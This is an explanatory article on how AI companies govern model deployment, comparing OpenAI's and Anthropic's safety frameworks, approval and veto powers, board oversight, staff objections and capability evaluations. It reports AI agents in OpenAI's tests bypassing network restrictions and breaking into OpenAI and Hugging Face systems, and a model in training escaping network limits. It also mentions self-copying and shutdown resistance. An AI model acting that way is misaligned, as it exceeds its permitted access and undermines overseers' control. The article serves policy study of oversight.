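# Governance of model deployment in AI organisations

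## What a deployment decision is and how a release proceeds

Deploying an AI model means putting it into use, whether for the public, selected customers, or the staff and systems of the company that built it. The governance of deployment covers how a company decides whether to deploy a model, what evidence it gathers first, and what it does once the model is in use. Most work on the subject concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because their developers think they could help someone build a biological weapon or run a large cyberattack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a policy for harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

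### Forms of deployment

The familiar form of deployment is a public product such as ChatGPT, where people use an app to interact with a model running on the developer's own computers. A developer can also sell access through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and use its answers. In both cases the developer keeps the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, so it can still block a user, add a filter or switch the model off. Limited access works the same way, but only selected users can use the model, such as security firms that the developer has vetted.

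In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's numerical weights. Anyone can then download them and retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and nobody can recall the copies.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. It can give a model more access than most customers would. OpenAI's employees can let a model use the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November 2026.

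### Why a release is several decisions

A model can be released in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research in sealed-off test environments, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Such a point is called an evaluation gate, and a model cannot advance past it until the company has run specified tests and reviewed the results.

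The gates have been moving earlier in development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. Ideally, that documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have long used something similar. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make the arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

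Deployment decisions continue after launch. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must reassess a model whenever a significant change in how people can use it makes the earlier reports a poor fit. The framework's examples are publishing the weights, adding major features and allowing fine-tuning, in which customers retrain the model on their own data. Reassessment is needed because the evidence is tied to the conditions of a particular deployment. A model may be safe enough behind an interface where the developer monitors the traffic, but that finding is of little use once the weights are on the internet and nobody monitors how they are used.

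### Frontier safety frameworks and the if-then rule

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the central rule of most frameworks, if a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer must have safeguards in place before taking the model further. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk, such as refusals, misuse filters, access limits, monitoring and security against theft of the weights.

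OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before it deploys such a model externally. A model is Critical in biology if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. For a Critical model, the safeguards must be in place during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them.

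An if-then commitment lets a company bind itself before it knows when a capability will arrive, without burdening models too weak to matter. But someone has to decide when the condition has been met, usually on incomplete evidence.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in its model Astra. It paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold. It said that, given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI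 had therefore responded on suspicion alone, as a cautious reading of the rule would require. Its plan for what to do at the Critical level was less ready. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but in August 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company was still looking to revise it.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, covers twelve companies' policies as of December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, but only nine had capability thresholds (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not), and only nine gave conditions for halting a deployment. Someone judging a company's policy should therefore check whether it includes such conditions.

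### One model from candidate to reassessment

Heron is an invented model at an invented company that has copied OpenAI's procedure. It starts as a release candidate, a saved version of the model that the company proposes to put into use. The company first checks whether its framework applies, which it does because Heron is a new frontier model for outside customers. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether the framework applies. At OpenAI, the SAG is the group of company leaders that reviews test results and safeguards and recommends whether to deploy.

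Testers next measure the model's capabilities, using a variant that almost never refuses rather than the version customers will get. They run it at its strongest settings, with the best available supporting software for using tools and working through long tasks. This effort to draw out the most a model can do is called elicitation. OpenAI still treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since users may find better methods later.

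The first tests are automated, and each has an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Suppose the company set 60 per cent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting and Heron scores 68 per cent. Staff write up the scores, with any doubts about the tests, in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can then find that Heron has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve attacks by human experts, laboratory studies, or work by a third-party evaluator (an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims). In this case the SAG asks for a deep dive by biologists, who find that Heron gives novices real help, and the SAG treats the model as High.

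Staff now list the ways Heron could lead to severe harm, match safeguards to each, and set a standard each safeguard must meet. Heron will refuse dangerous requests, a second model will scan the traffic, and people who keep making such requests will lose their accounts. Testers find a jailbreak, a wording that gets past the refusals. Engineers fix it and the testers try again. The results go into a Safeguards Report, along with the known limitations and an estimate of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

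After receiving both reports, the SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. For Heron, it proposes releasing to vetted customers first. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision and accepts the residual risk, with the board overseeing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion policy written to meet legal requirements, also commits the company to documenting why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. Those conditions are easy to skip but probably the most useful part of the file, because the people monitoring the model can use them to recognise when the decision should be reopened.

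When Heron launches, the company publishes a system card (sometimes called a model card), a public document in which it reports its tests of the model and its reasons for release. It then monitors use through automated detection, human review and user reports. Two months later, investigators notice a group spreading dangerous questions across dozens of accounts, so the company reviews its safeguards and tightens its identity checks. In the autumn, the sales team wants to offer fine-tuning. Customers could use it to train away the model's refusals, so the old Safeguards Report no longer applies and the company sends Heron back to safeguard testing.

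The table gives the paper trail for these steps as OpenAI describes it in its two frameworks.

| Step | Document | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Release candidate | No named document; a finding on whether the framework applies | SAG, in doubtful cases |
| Capability tests | Capabilities Report | SAG |
| Safeguard tests | Safeguards Report | SAG |
| Review | Recommendation, with reasons | Company leadership |
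| Approval | Justification for accepting the residual risk | Internal record; a board committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it |
| Launch | Published results and reasoning, usually a system card | The public |
| Monitoring | Findings on possible incidents | Internal response teams; authorities, if the incident is reportable |
| Reassessment | New or revised Capabilities or Safeguards Report | SAG |

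Real releases are less orderly than Heron's. OpenAI starts work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before the formal finding. It also expects most deployments to reuse safeguards it has already tested, so many releases would need far less new work.

### Where the frameworks came from

Staged release predates all of these policies. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version because it was concerned that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August while it looked for signs of misuse, and the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November. OpenAI judged each step as it came, without the predefined thresholds and responses that later frameworks added.

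METR introduced the concept of such a policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its RSP, that September. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, recounts that Anthropic defined capability levels with matching protections and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place in time.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. Under it, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. To get the rating after safeguards, staff reran the same capability tests on the safeguarded model. OpenAI judged this method flawed and in 2025 began assessing each safeguard separately instead, which is why Heron needed two reports.

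At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish protocols of this kind. Four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists only twelve companies with a published policy by December 2025, so on that count at least eight of the twenty signatories had not yet published one. Publication became mandatory for some developers in 2026 under laws such as California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach.

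On 24 February 2026, while lawmakers were making frameworks compulsory, Anthropic, which had written the first one, dropped its commitment to pause. It argued mainly that the level of risk depends on every developer, so a company that stops alone falls behind less careful rivals. It also conceded that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because a declaration would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it better than a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that an escape clause had always made the promise conditional. Any company that decides for itself whether a threshold has been crossed, and must pay for the response, has the same incentive.

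### What outsiders can see

Frameworks and system cards are public. For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the capability results in each area and its reasons for deploying, as well as the safeguards if the model is beyond the High threshold. It may redact or summarise any of this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the adoption of model and system cards across the wider industry as uneven, and adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

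The deliberation mostly stays inside the company. OpenAI records the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and its employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. It does not commit to publishing the recommendation, minutes or dissent, so readers of the system card might never learn if the leadership overruled the SAG. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which set out its overall assessment of risk and its reasons for proceeding, and shares unredacted versions with much of its staff. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

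Outside assessors work under limits even when a developer invites them in. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations place assessors inside the company, among them Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell its assessors in discussion only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

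## Assigning the power to approve and to stop a release

In the Heron example, the Safety Advisory Group read every report and proposed a narrower release, but it could not have stopped the launch on its own. If the chief executive had decided to sell Heron to everyone, the company would have recorded the group's objection and released the model anyway, unless the board intervened.

### Four powers over a release

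When a company says that its safety team "signs off" on a model, it could mean any of four things. The team may supply evidence, as Heron's testers did when they ran the laboratory test and reported 68 per cent. It may use the evidence to make a recommendation that someone else is free to reject. It may decide whether the model is released. Or it may hold a veto, which is the power to block a release that others want, or the related power to reverse a decision afterwards.

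You can tell which power a team has by what happens when it objects to a release that everyone else wants. If the release goes ahead anyway, the team only has the power to recommend, whatever the team is called.

Being able to block a release matters more than being able to reverse it. A company that keeps the weights can switch a model off, but it cannot take back answers the model has already given. After an open-weight release, the company cannot switch off the copies that others have downloaded.

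*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as requiring identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. Under the paper's distinction between technical and institutional control, an off switch provides only technical control, which is the ability to stop the system, while institutional control requires someone with the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop.

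### OpenAI's advisory group and deciding executive

Heron's company took its rules from Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, 15 April 2025). Under that appendix, OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) taking part, so the group cannot "filibuster".

The leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership can renew. OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a divided SAG can still produce a recommendation. Appendix B does not require the chair to report a minority view.

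The SAG does make the final decision on some earlier questions. It settles doubtful cases about scope and approves the threat models, which are the company's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. These powers matter because a model that the SAG rules out of scope never reaches the later steps.

Suppose the SAG finds Heron's safeguards insufficient and the chief executive launches anyway. Appendix B allows this, subject to oversight by the board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). But it does not require the chief executive to tell the committee that he or she has overruled the SAG, or to wait while the committee reviews the decision. The committee gets "visibility into processes", which is of little use if nobody tells it about the disagreement in time.

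OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which the company prepared for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, says the SSC has the stronger power to delay a release until the safety concerns are resolved. Version 2 of the framework, published two months later, neither repeated nor withdrew this power. A similar policy should include the power to delay in the approval procedure itself, along with a rule on when the committee hears about a planned release.

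Appendix B also has a fast track for rare cases where a risk of severe harm develops quickly, for instance because the company's understanding of a model's safety has changed. The company can ask the SAG to process the report urgently, and the SAG chair should coordinate with the leadership on an immediate response. If a tester discovered on a Friday night that one prompt defeats all of Heron's refusals, the chair could call the chief executive. Under the rule against filibusters, the chief executive could then withdraw the model without waiting for the SAG to meet, so the rule favours safety in this case. But OpenAI sets no deadline for the urgent review, and Appendix B does not name anyone who may withdraw the model if nobody can reach the chief executive or a delegate.

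OpenAI's later documents are somewhat less clear. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its determinations at each stage of a model's life "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, whereas under Appendix B the SAG reviews every deployment within the framework's scope. The looser wording may only mean that many stage reviews fall outside that scope, but it leaves unclear which ones reached the SAG.

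The Frontier Governance Framework gives a second board, that of OpenAI Ireland, oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI Ireland is the subsidiary that provides the company's most capable models in the EU. For the details of deployment decisions, OpenAI refers readers back to Appendix B, which does not mention the Irish board. So it is unclear what would happen if the Irish directors wanted to stop a model that the chief executive had approved.

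All of this may change, since OpenAI was already revising the Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

### Anthropic's two officers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.1, 2 April 2026) assigns approval to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The main document they review is the Risk Report. Internal experts draft it, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the RSO then read the report and the feedback, and decide whether the assessment is adequate and which development or deployment plans can follow from it.

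The RSO's other duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions, checking major contracts against the policy, making sure the work has enough resources, and interpreting the policy where it is unclear.

On a plain reading, the RSO and the chief executive must both agree, which would give the RSO a veto over the chief executive. The SAG has no comparable power. But Anthropic does not state this explicitly, and the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two. It also does not specify who appoints the RSO or who can dismiss them. If the chief executive can do both, the veto works only if the chief executive is willing to accept it.

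The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) normally learn of an approval after it is made. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the Trust can elect some of the company's directors. Once the two officers approve a Risk Report, they must promptly send the board and the Trust their decision, the report and the internal feedback. Directors therefore see the criticisms that staff raised. Appendix B does not guarantee that OpenAI's directors will see such criticisms.

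The weak point is that Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each model. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, version 3.1 requires it to publish a discussion of how the model changes the risk analysis, but does not require it to notify the board separately. Anthropic (2026) lists two later versions on its policy page. Version 3.2, of 29 April, gave the Trust regular briefings and a say in external review, which should narrow this gap, at least for the Trust. Version 3.3, of 26 May, refined the handling of updates between reports. None of the listed changes alters who approves a release.

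The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report themselves when an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This argument holds that a company's models add relatively little danger because other developers' models already impose so much. It can be true, but every developer can make it about every other, so it is sensible not to leave the decision to the people who want to release the model. However, someone must still judge whether the argument plays a "major role", and that will most likely be the officers who approve the report.

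OpenAI has a related provision that does not require the extra approval. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. The framework gives the board no special role in this decision, so the chief executive would presumably make it as usual.

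The table sets the two companies' rules side by side.

| Question | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 (15 April 2025) | Anthropic, RSP v3.1 (2 April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the evidence? | Testing staff, with outside experts where the SAG wants them | Internal experts, with comments from colleagues and usually from outsiders |
| Who recommends? | The SAG | No standing committee; the officers receive a draft report and feedback |
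| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the RSO |
| Who can reverse the decision? | The board | No express power in the policy |
| When does the board learn of it? | When it asks, or through its general view of the process | Promptly after approval of a Risk Report |
| When must the board approve first? | Never | When marginal risk plays a major role; the Trust must approve too |
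| What happens in an emergency? | Fast-track review; the SAG chair and the leadership coordinate | No special procedure for approvals |
| Who can change the policy? | The leadership, on the SAG's recommendation | The board, after consulting the Trust; the two officers propose |

The last row may be the most important in the long run. OpenAI's chief executive can approve a new version of the rules through the same process as a release, whereas Anthropic's chief executive needs the board's approval. But a board that agrees with management will approve what management proposes, and in February 2026 Anthropic's arrangement did not prevent the company from dropping its commitment to pause.

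### One accountable person or a committee

A committee brings together people who know different things. A biologist may see that a test was too easy, while a security engineer notices that the account checks would not stop a determined group. OpenAI says the SAG's purpose is to provide a diversity of perspectives. But when a committee decides, each member can assume that someone else has taken responsibility. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want a named person on every consequential decision, though they add that naming someone should not make one individual answer for the failure of a whole institution.

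OpenAI combines an advisory committee with a single decision-maker. This has some of the benefits of both, but it works only if the decision-maker has to respond to the advice. A company could require a chief executive who rejects a recommendation to write down the reasons before the launch and send them to the board. This would take perhaps an hour and would close the gap in Appendix B.

There is a good case for giving the chief executive the final decision on a release. Experts will sometimes disagree, and someone has to decide. The chief executive can weigh considerations that a safety reviewer does not see, such as what defenders lose if a useful security tool is not released, and can also assign the money and staff that a safeguard needs. An official whose only power is to refuse loses little by refusing, and may do it too readily.

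However, the chief executive is under more commercial pressure than almost anyone else in the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large needs models to sell. The leaders of the largest laboratories have also said publicly that progress is too fast and that none of them can slow down alone, so a chief executive may privately want to wait and still approve the release.

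The two sides of this argument are easier to reconcile if the power to approve and the power to stop belong to different people. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that before a rocket launch, the controllers ask every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. An AI company could leave approval with the chief executive but let the SAG chair or the RSO hold a release for, say, 72 hours while a board committee reads the objection. Someone would occasionally misuse the hold and delay a release by three days, but that seems minor compared with a release that nobody can take back.

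### Reviewers inside or outside the product line

Reviewers who work closely with the people building a model hear about problems early. They know which tests the team skipped and can get a safeguard changed while that is still easy. OpenAI's early start on safeguards would be hard to manage if reviewers joined only at the end.

Such reviewers may also depend on the people whose work they judge. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the challenge to come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the release. They cite NASA, where a separate team checks any software whose failure could kill astronauts. The team has its own managers and budget because NASA considers technical, managerial and financial independence all necessary.

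By that standard, neither company's reviewers are independent. Appendix B does not bar the head of a product from joining the SAG, and when the year ends, the leadership can replace a member who keeps recommending delay. Anthropic's RSO is an employee, and no employee can be financially independent of an employer. But a board could take over the appointment and dismissal of the RSO or the SAG chair without any new law or outside body.

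The people in these posts also change. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving in July amid a wider leadership shake-up. Such a departure need not weaken the safety work, but the new head will find it easier to refuse a release if the job formally includes that authority than if it depended on the predecessor's standing with the chief executive.

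Independence also has limits. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's training and security tests bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Even a fully independent officer with complete authority to stop the work could not have used it between May and July without knowing what the traffic meant. Engineers who see odd traffic need a quick route to someone who can work out what it means, and that person may well be an insider.

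### Board review before or after the decision

For routine releases, directors' time is probably better spent on review afterwards than on approval beforehand. Boards meet occasionally, and directors know less about a model than the people who tested it. OpenAI says it deploys improved models more often than ever. If directors had to approve each one, they would soon do so without scrutiny. They would also find it awkward to criticise a release they had approved, whereas a board that reviews releases afterwards can judge management more independently.

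The case for prior board review depends on whether the company could reverse the release. A company can withdraw a customer tool that turns out worse than expected, but it cannot take back model weights once it has published them. A reasonable rule would send a release to the board beforehand when the company cannot reverse it, when the model is the first to cross a capability threshold, or when the chief executive wants to overrule the safety reviewers. Anthropic's rule on marginal risk is similarly limited to the kind of decision where management's judgement is least reliable.

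Directors must also be willing to use the power. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA later said that its powers also needed strengthening, so timidity may not be the whole explanation. But people who are used to sending warnings may keep sending them when they should act.

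### How staff can object

Employees are often the first to know that a test was poor or that someone skipped a step. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to raise concerns about possible violations of the framework or about how the company is implementing it. OpenAI commits to tracking and investigating reports, and to taking corrective action where it finds them justified.

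Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can report possible breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive outside the RSO's reporting line. If the complaint is about the RSO, the options must include a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, to protect people who report from retaliation, and to update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly.

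Anthropic also commits not to use non-disparagement agreements, contracts that forbid criticism of the company, in ways that could stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026 it published an updated reporting policy that lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. This addition is useful because an engineer who is unsure of the rules may well prefer to ask before making an accusation.

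These channels are mostly for reporting broken rules, but someone can believe a release is dangerous even when nobody has broken any. If the chief executive of Heron's company overrules the SAG, as the procedure allows, an engineer who believes the release will get people killed has no violation to report. Anthropic's internal feedback on Risk Reports is more useful for this kind of objection, because the comments go to the board and the Trust with the report. OpenAI's wording about concerns over "implementation" might also cover it, but the framework does not say that such a concern reaches the person deciding, or that anyone must answer it before launch.

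Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord, the andon cord, that stops the whole factory, and nobody may punish the worker for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want similar protection for people who object to an AI release. They propose a record, written before the company acts, of who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The company would later add what happened. An independent supervisor would see the full record. The public would get a summary that named anyone who had overridden a warning but left out the challengers' names, so that a junior employee could object without being punished later.

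A record like this can become a formality if the company logs the objection after the decision, when it can no longer change anything. If people expect punishment whenever a decision turns out badly, they may also avoid difficult decisions, as a surgeon might turn away the sickest patients to keep a low death rate. The paper proposes reviewing whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing, and not punishing anyone for a reasonable decision that ended badly.

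### The test in *Who Can Say No?*

The paper asks every developer who inside the organisation can stop a system, who outside can check the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. Rosenbacke and colleagues expected vague replies, so they set a minimum for an answer. It must contain:

- a named person who owns the decision, not a committee or a job title;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so;
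- a number that someone else could measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that someone has used, or has tested under independent observation, or else an honest statement that neither has happened.

They would rather read that a company has never stopped a release than a description of its process. They also don't treat a high number of stops as a good score, since frequent stops could mean either alert reviewers or careless work earlier on. They most value the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to stop a release.

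OpenAI does best on the power to stop. The company says it has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. After a model in training got past network restrictions on 20 September 2026, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. It has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

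These were real stops, reported with figures, but they mostly concern technical control. The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the instruction, so they exclude the time a worrying sign takes to reach a person authorised to give it. In the Hugging Face case, recognising the problem took about two months. In its November account of the pauses and of the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI identifies the decision-maker only as "we". An outsider cannot tell from this whether the SAG recommended the stops, whether the chief executive ordered them, or whether the SSC ever used its power to delay.

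Of the other elements, Appendix B includes a clear date and a default owner, the chief executive. But OpenAI does not commit to naming the delegate when someone else makes the decision, or to publishing how many SAG recommendations the leadership rejected and how many releases changed after a challenge.

Anthropic's policy is just as clear about its date, and better on ownership because it gives the decision to two specific officers. It identifies them only by title, so to pass, the company would have to attach names to particular decisions. The quarterly reports to the board must contain some of the data for a useful number, but the policy does not require Anthropic to publish that number or rehearse a stop. Version 3.1 makes it clearer that Anthropic can pause whenever it thinks it should, but does not show who would decide to do so.

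The paper also covers whether a stop would hold if competitors carried on. Anthropic's answer is unusually direct. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, meaning one that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, it commits to delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so the stop would not hold against a close rival.

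Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory, Microsoft included, that had described anyone outside the company with the power to stop anything. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown. That rule governs the models' behaviour but does not specify who gives the order.

Passing the test would not make a company safe. The paper concedes that the theories behind its proposals do not establish that the proposals will work. For historical support, it collects fifty older mechanisms, almost all of which began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. That is encouraging, but a collection of rules that caught on is a poor guide to how many similar attempts failed.

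The "governance map" is the easiest of its proposals to carry out and may be the most useful to someone running an approval process. The map is a published list of who holds each power, who can override that person, and which body must be told about the override. OpenAI could already fill in most of it from Appendix B, but would have to create the entry for who must be told when the chief executive overrules the SAG.

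## Setting the evaluations a model must pass

The people who approve a release rely on test results, so those who choose the tests and pass marks strongly influence the decision. Heron scored 68 per cent against an indicative threshold of 60, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) called in biologists. If the company had set the threshold at 70, the SAG might have cleared the model that afternoon.

### From a feared harm to a pass mark

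A deployment gate starts with a threat model. OpenAI gives a harm its own thresholds only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path from the model to the harm, the company must be able to measure the relevant capability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

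Requiring capabilities to be measurable is sensible, but it rules out a required evaluation for any danger nobody knows how to test. OpenAI keeps a second list for capabilities that do not meet the criteria, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. It studies these but sets no High or Critical thresholds for them.

The company then turns the threat model into a capability threshold, such as giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. No company can test this directly, because it would have to ask novices to make the weapon. Instead, testers identify the missing skill that stops novices today and look for a harmless task that requires it.

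In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI hypothesises that laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. OpenAI therefore gave Astra four sets of questions on these skills and compared its scores with those of human experts.

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Basis for the threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
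|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | Estimated 80th percentile of 36 virology experts | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 108 | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | The experts' most common answer to each question | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 156 | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 PhD scientists | 48.44% | 63.46% |

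The thresholds are less exact than they look. With 12 scientists, the 80th percentile depends on how the best two or three did, and a different 12 could easily have moved it by several points.

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds after the adjustment for refusals. As a precaution, OpenAI then treated the model as High in biology, but noted that laboratory studies with real people might change that conclusion.

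For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI had no convenient group of humans to compare with. It used four tests of biological design, such as predicting how well altered virus shells would package, and set preliminary thresholds based mostly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all four thresholds. On the virus-shell test, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, almost the same score as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

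Three of these four tests were new, and OpenAI published their pass marks in the same document as Astra's scores. Outsiders therefore have to trust that the company set the pass marks before it saw the results. They can't check this against the Preparedness Framework, which contains no pass marks, so OpenAI can change one without amending its policy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised clearer operational guidance on how the company evaluates models, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, objects that the framework gives almost no detail about the tests.

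### What the SAG can decide from a Capabilities Report

OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls "scalable evaluations", on every model the framework covers, because it releases models too often to convene a panel of virologists each time. Deep dives are slower and more expensive, and check whether the automated results mean what they appear to mean.

After reviewing a Capabilities Report, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can ask for a deep dive even if no score has crossed its indicative threshold. OpenAI bases the finding on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so the finding does not follow automatically from any one score.

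The notes in a Capabilities Report are as important as the numbers. Astra's raw score on the tacit-knowledge test was 63 per cent, well below the threshold of 80, because the model had refused many of the questions. A report with only the raw score would have wrongly placed the result below the threshold. A useful report should give the raw score and the score adjusted for refusals, the number of tasks, the settings and tools the testers used, and any defect they found in the test.

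### Changes that trigger a new test

OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. In practice, four kinds of change bring a model back to the testers:

- a new frontier model that the company plans to release to outsiders;
- a system that can act on its own and substantially advances the state of the art, even if only staff will use it;
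- a significant change in the conditions of use, such as fine-tuning access, published weights or major new features;
- a minor update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, that turns out unexpectedly capable.

New tools can change what a model is able to do as much as new training can. Suppose Heron passed its cyber tests as a chatbot, and the company now wants to let it run code and browse the web for hours at a time. The weights are identical, but a model that could only describe an attack may now be able to attempt one, and the old Capabilities Report covers only the chatbot.

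The fourth trigger is the hardest to apply, because a company that doesn't test a minor update may never notice an unexpected gain in capability. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for models derived from one that was below High, unless it has reason to believe capability has risen significantly. Companies could address this with little effort by running a short version of the automated tests on every update and the full set only on models whose scores change.

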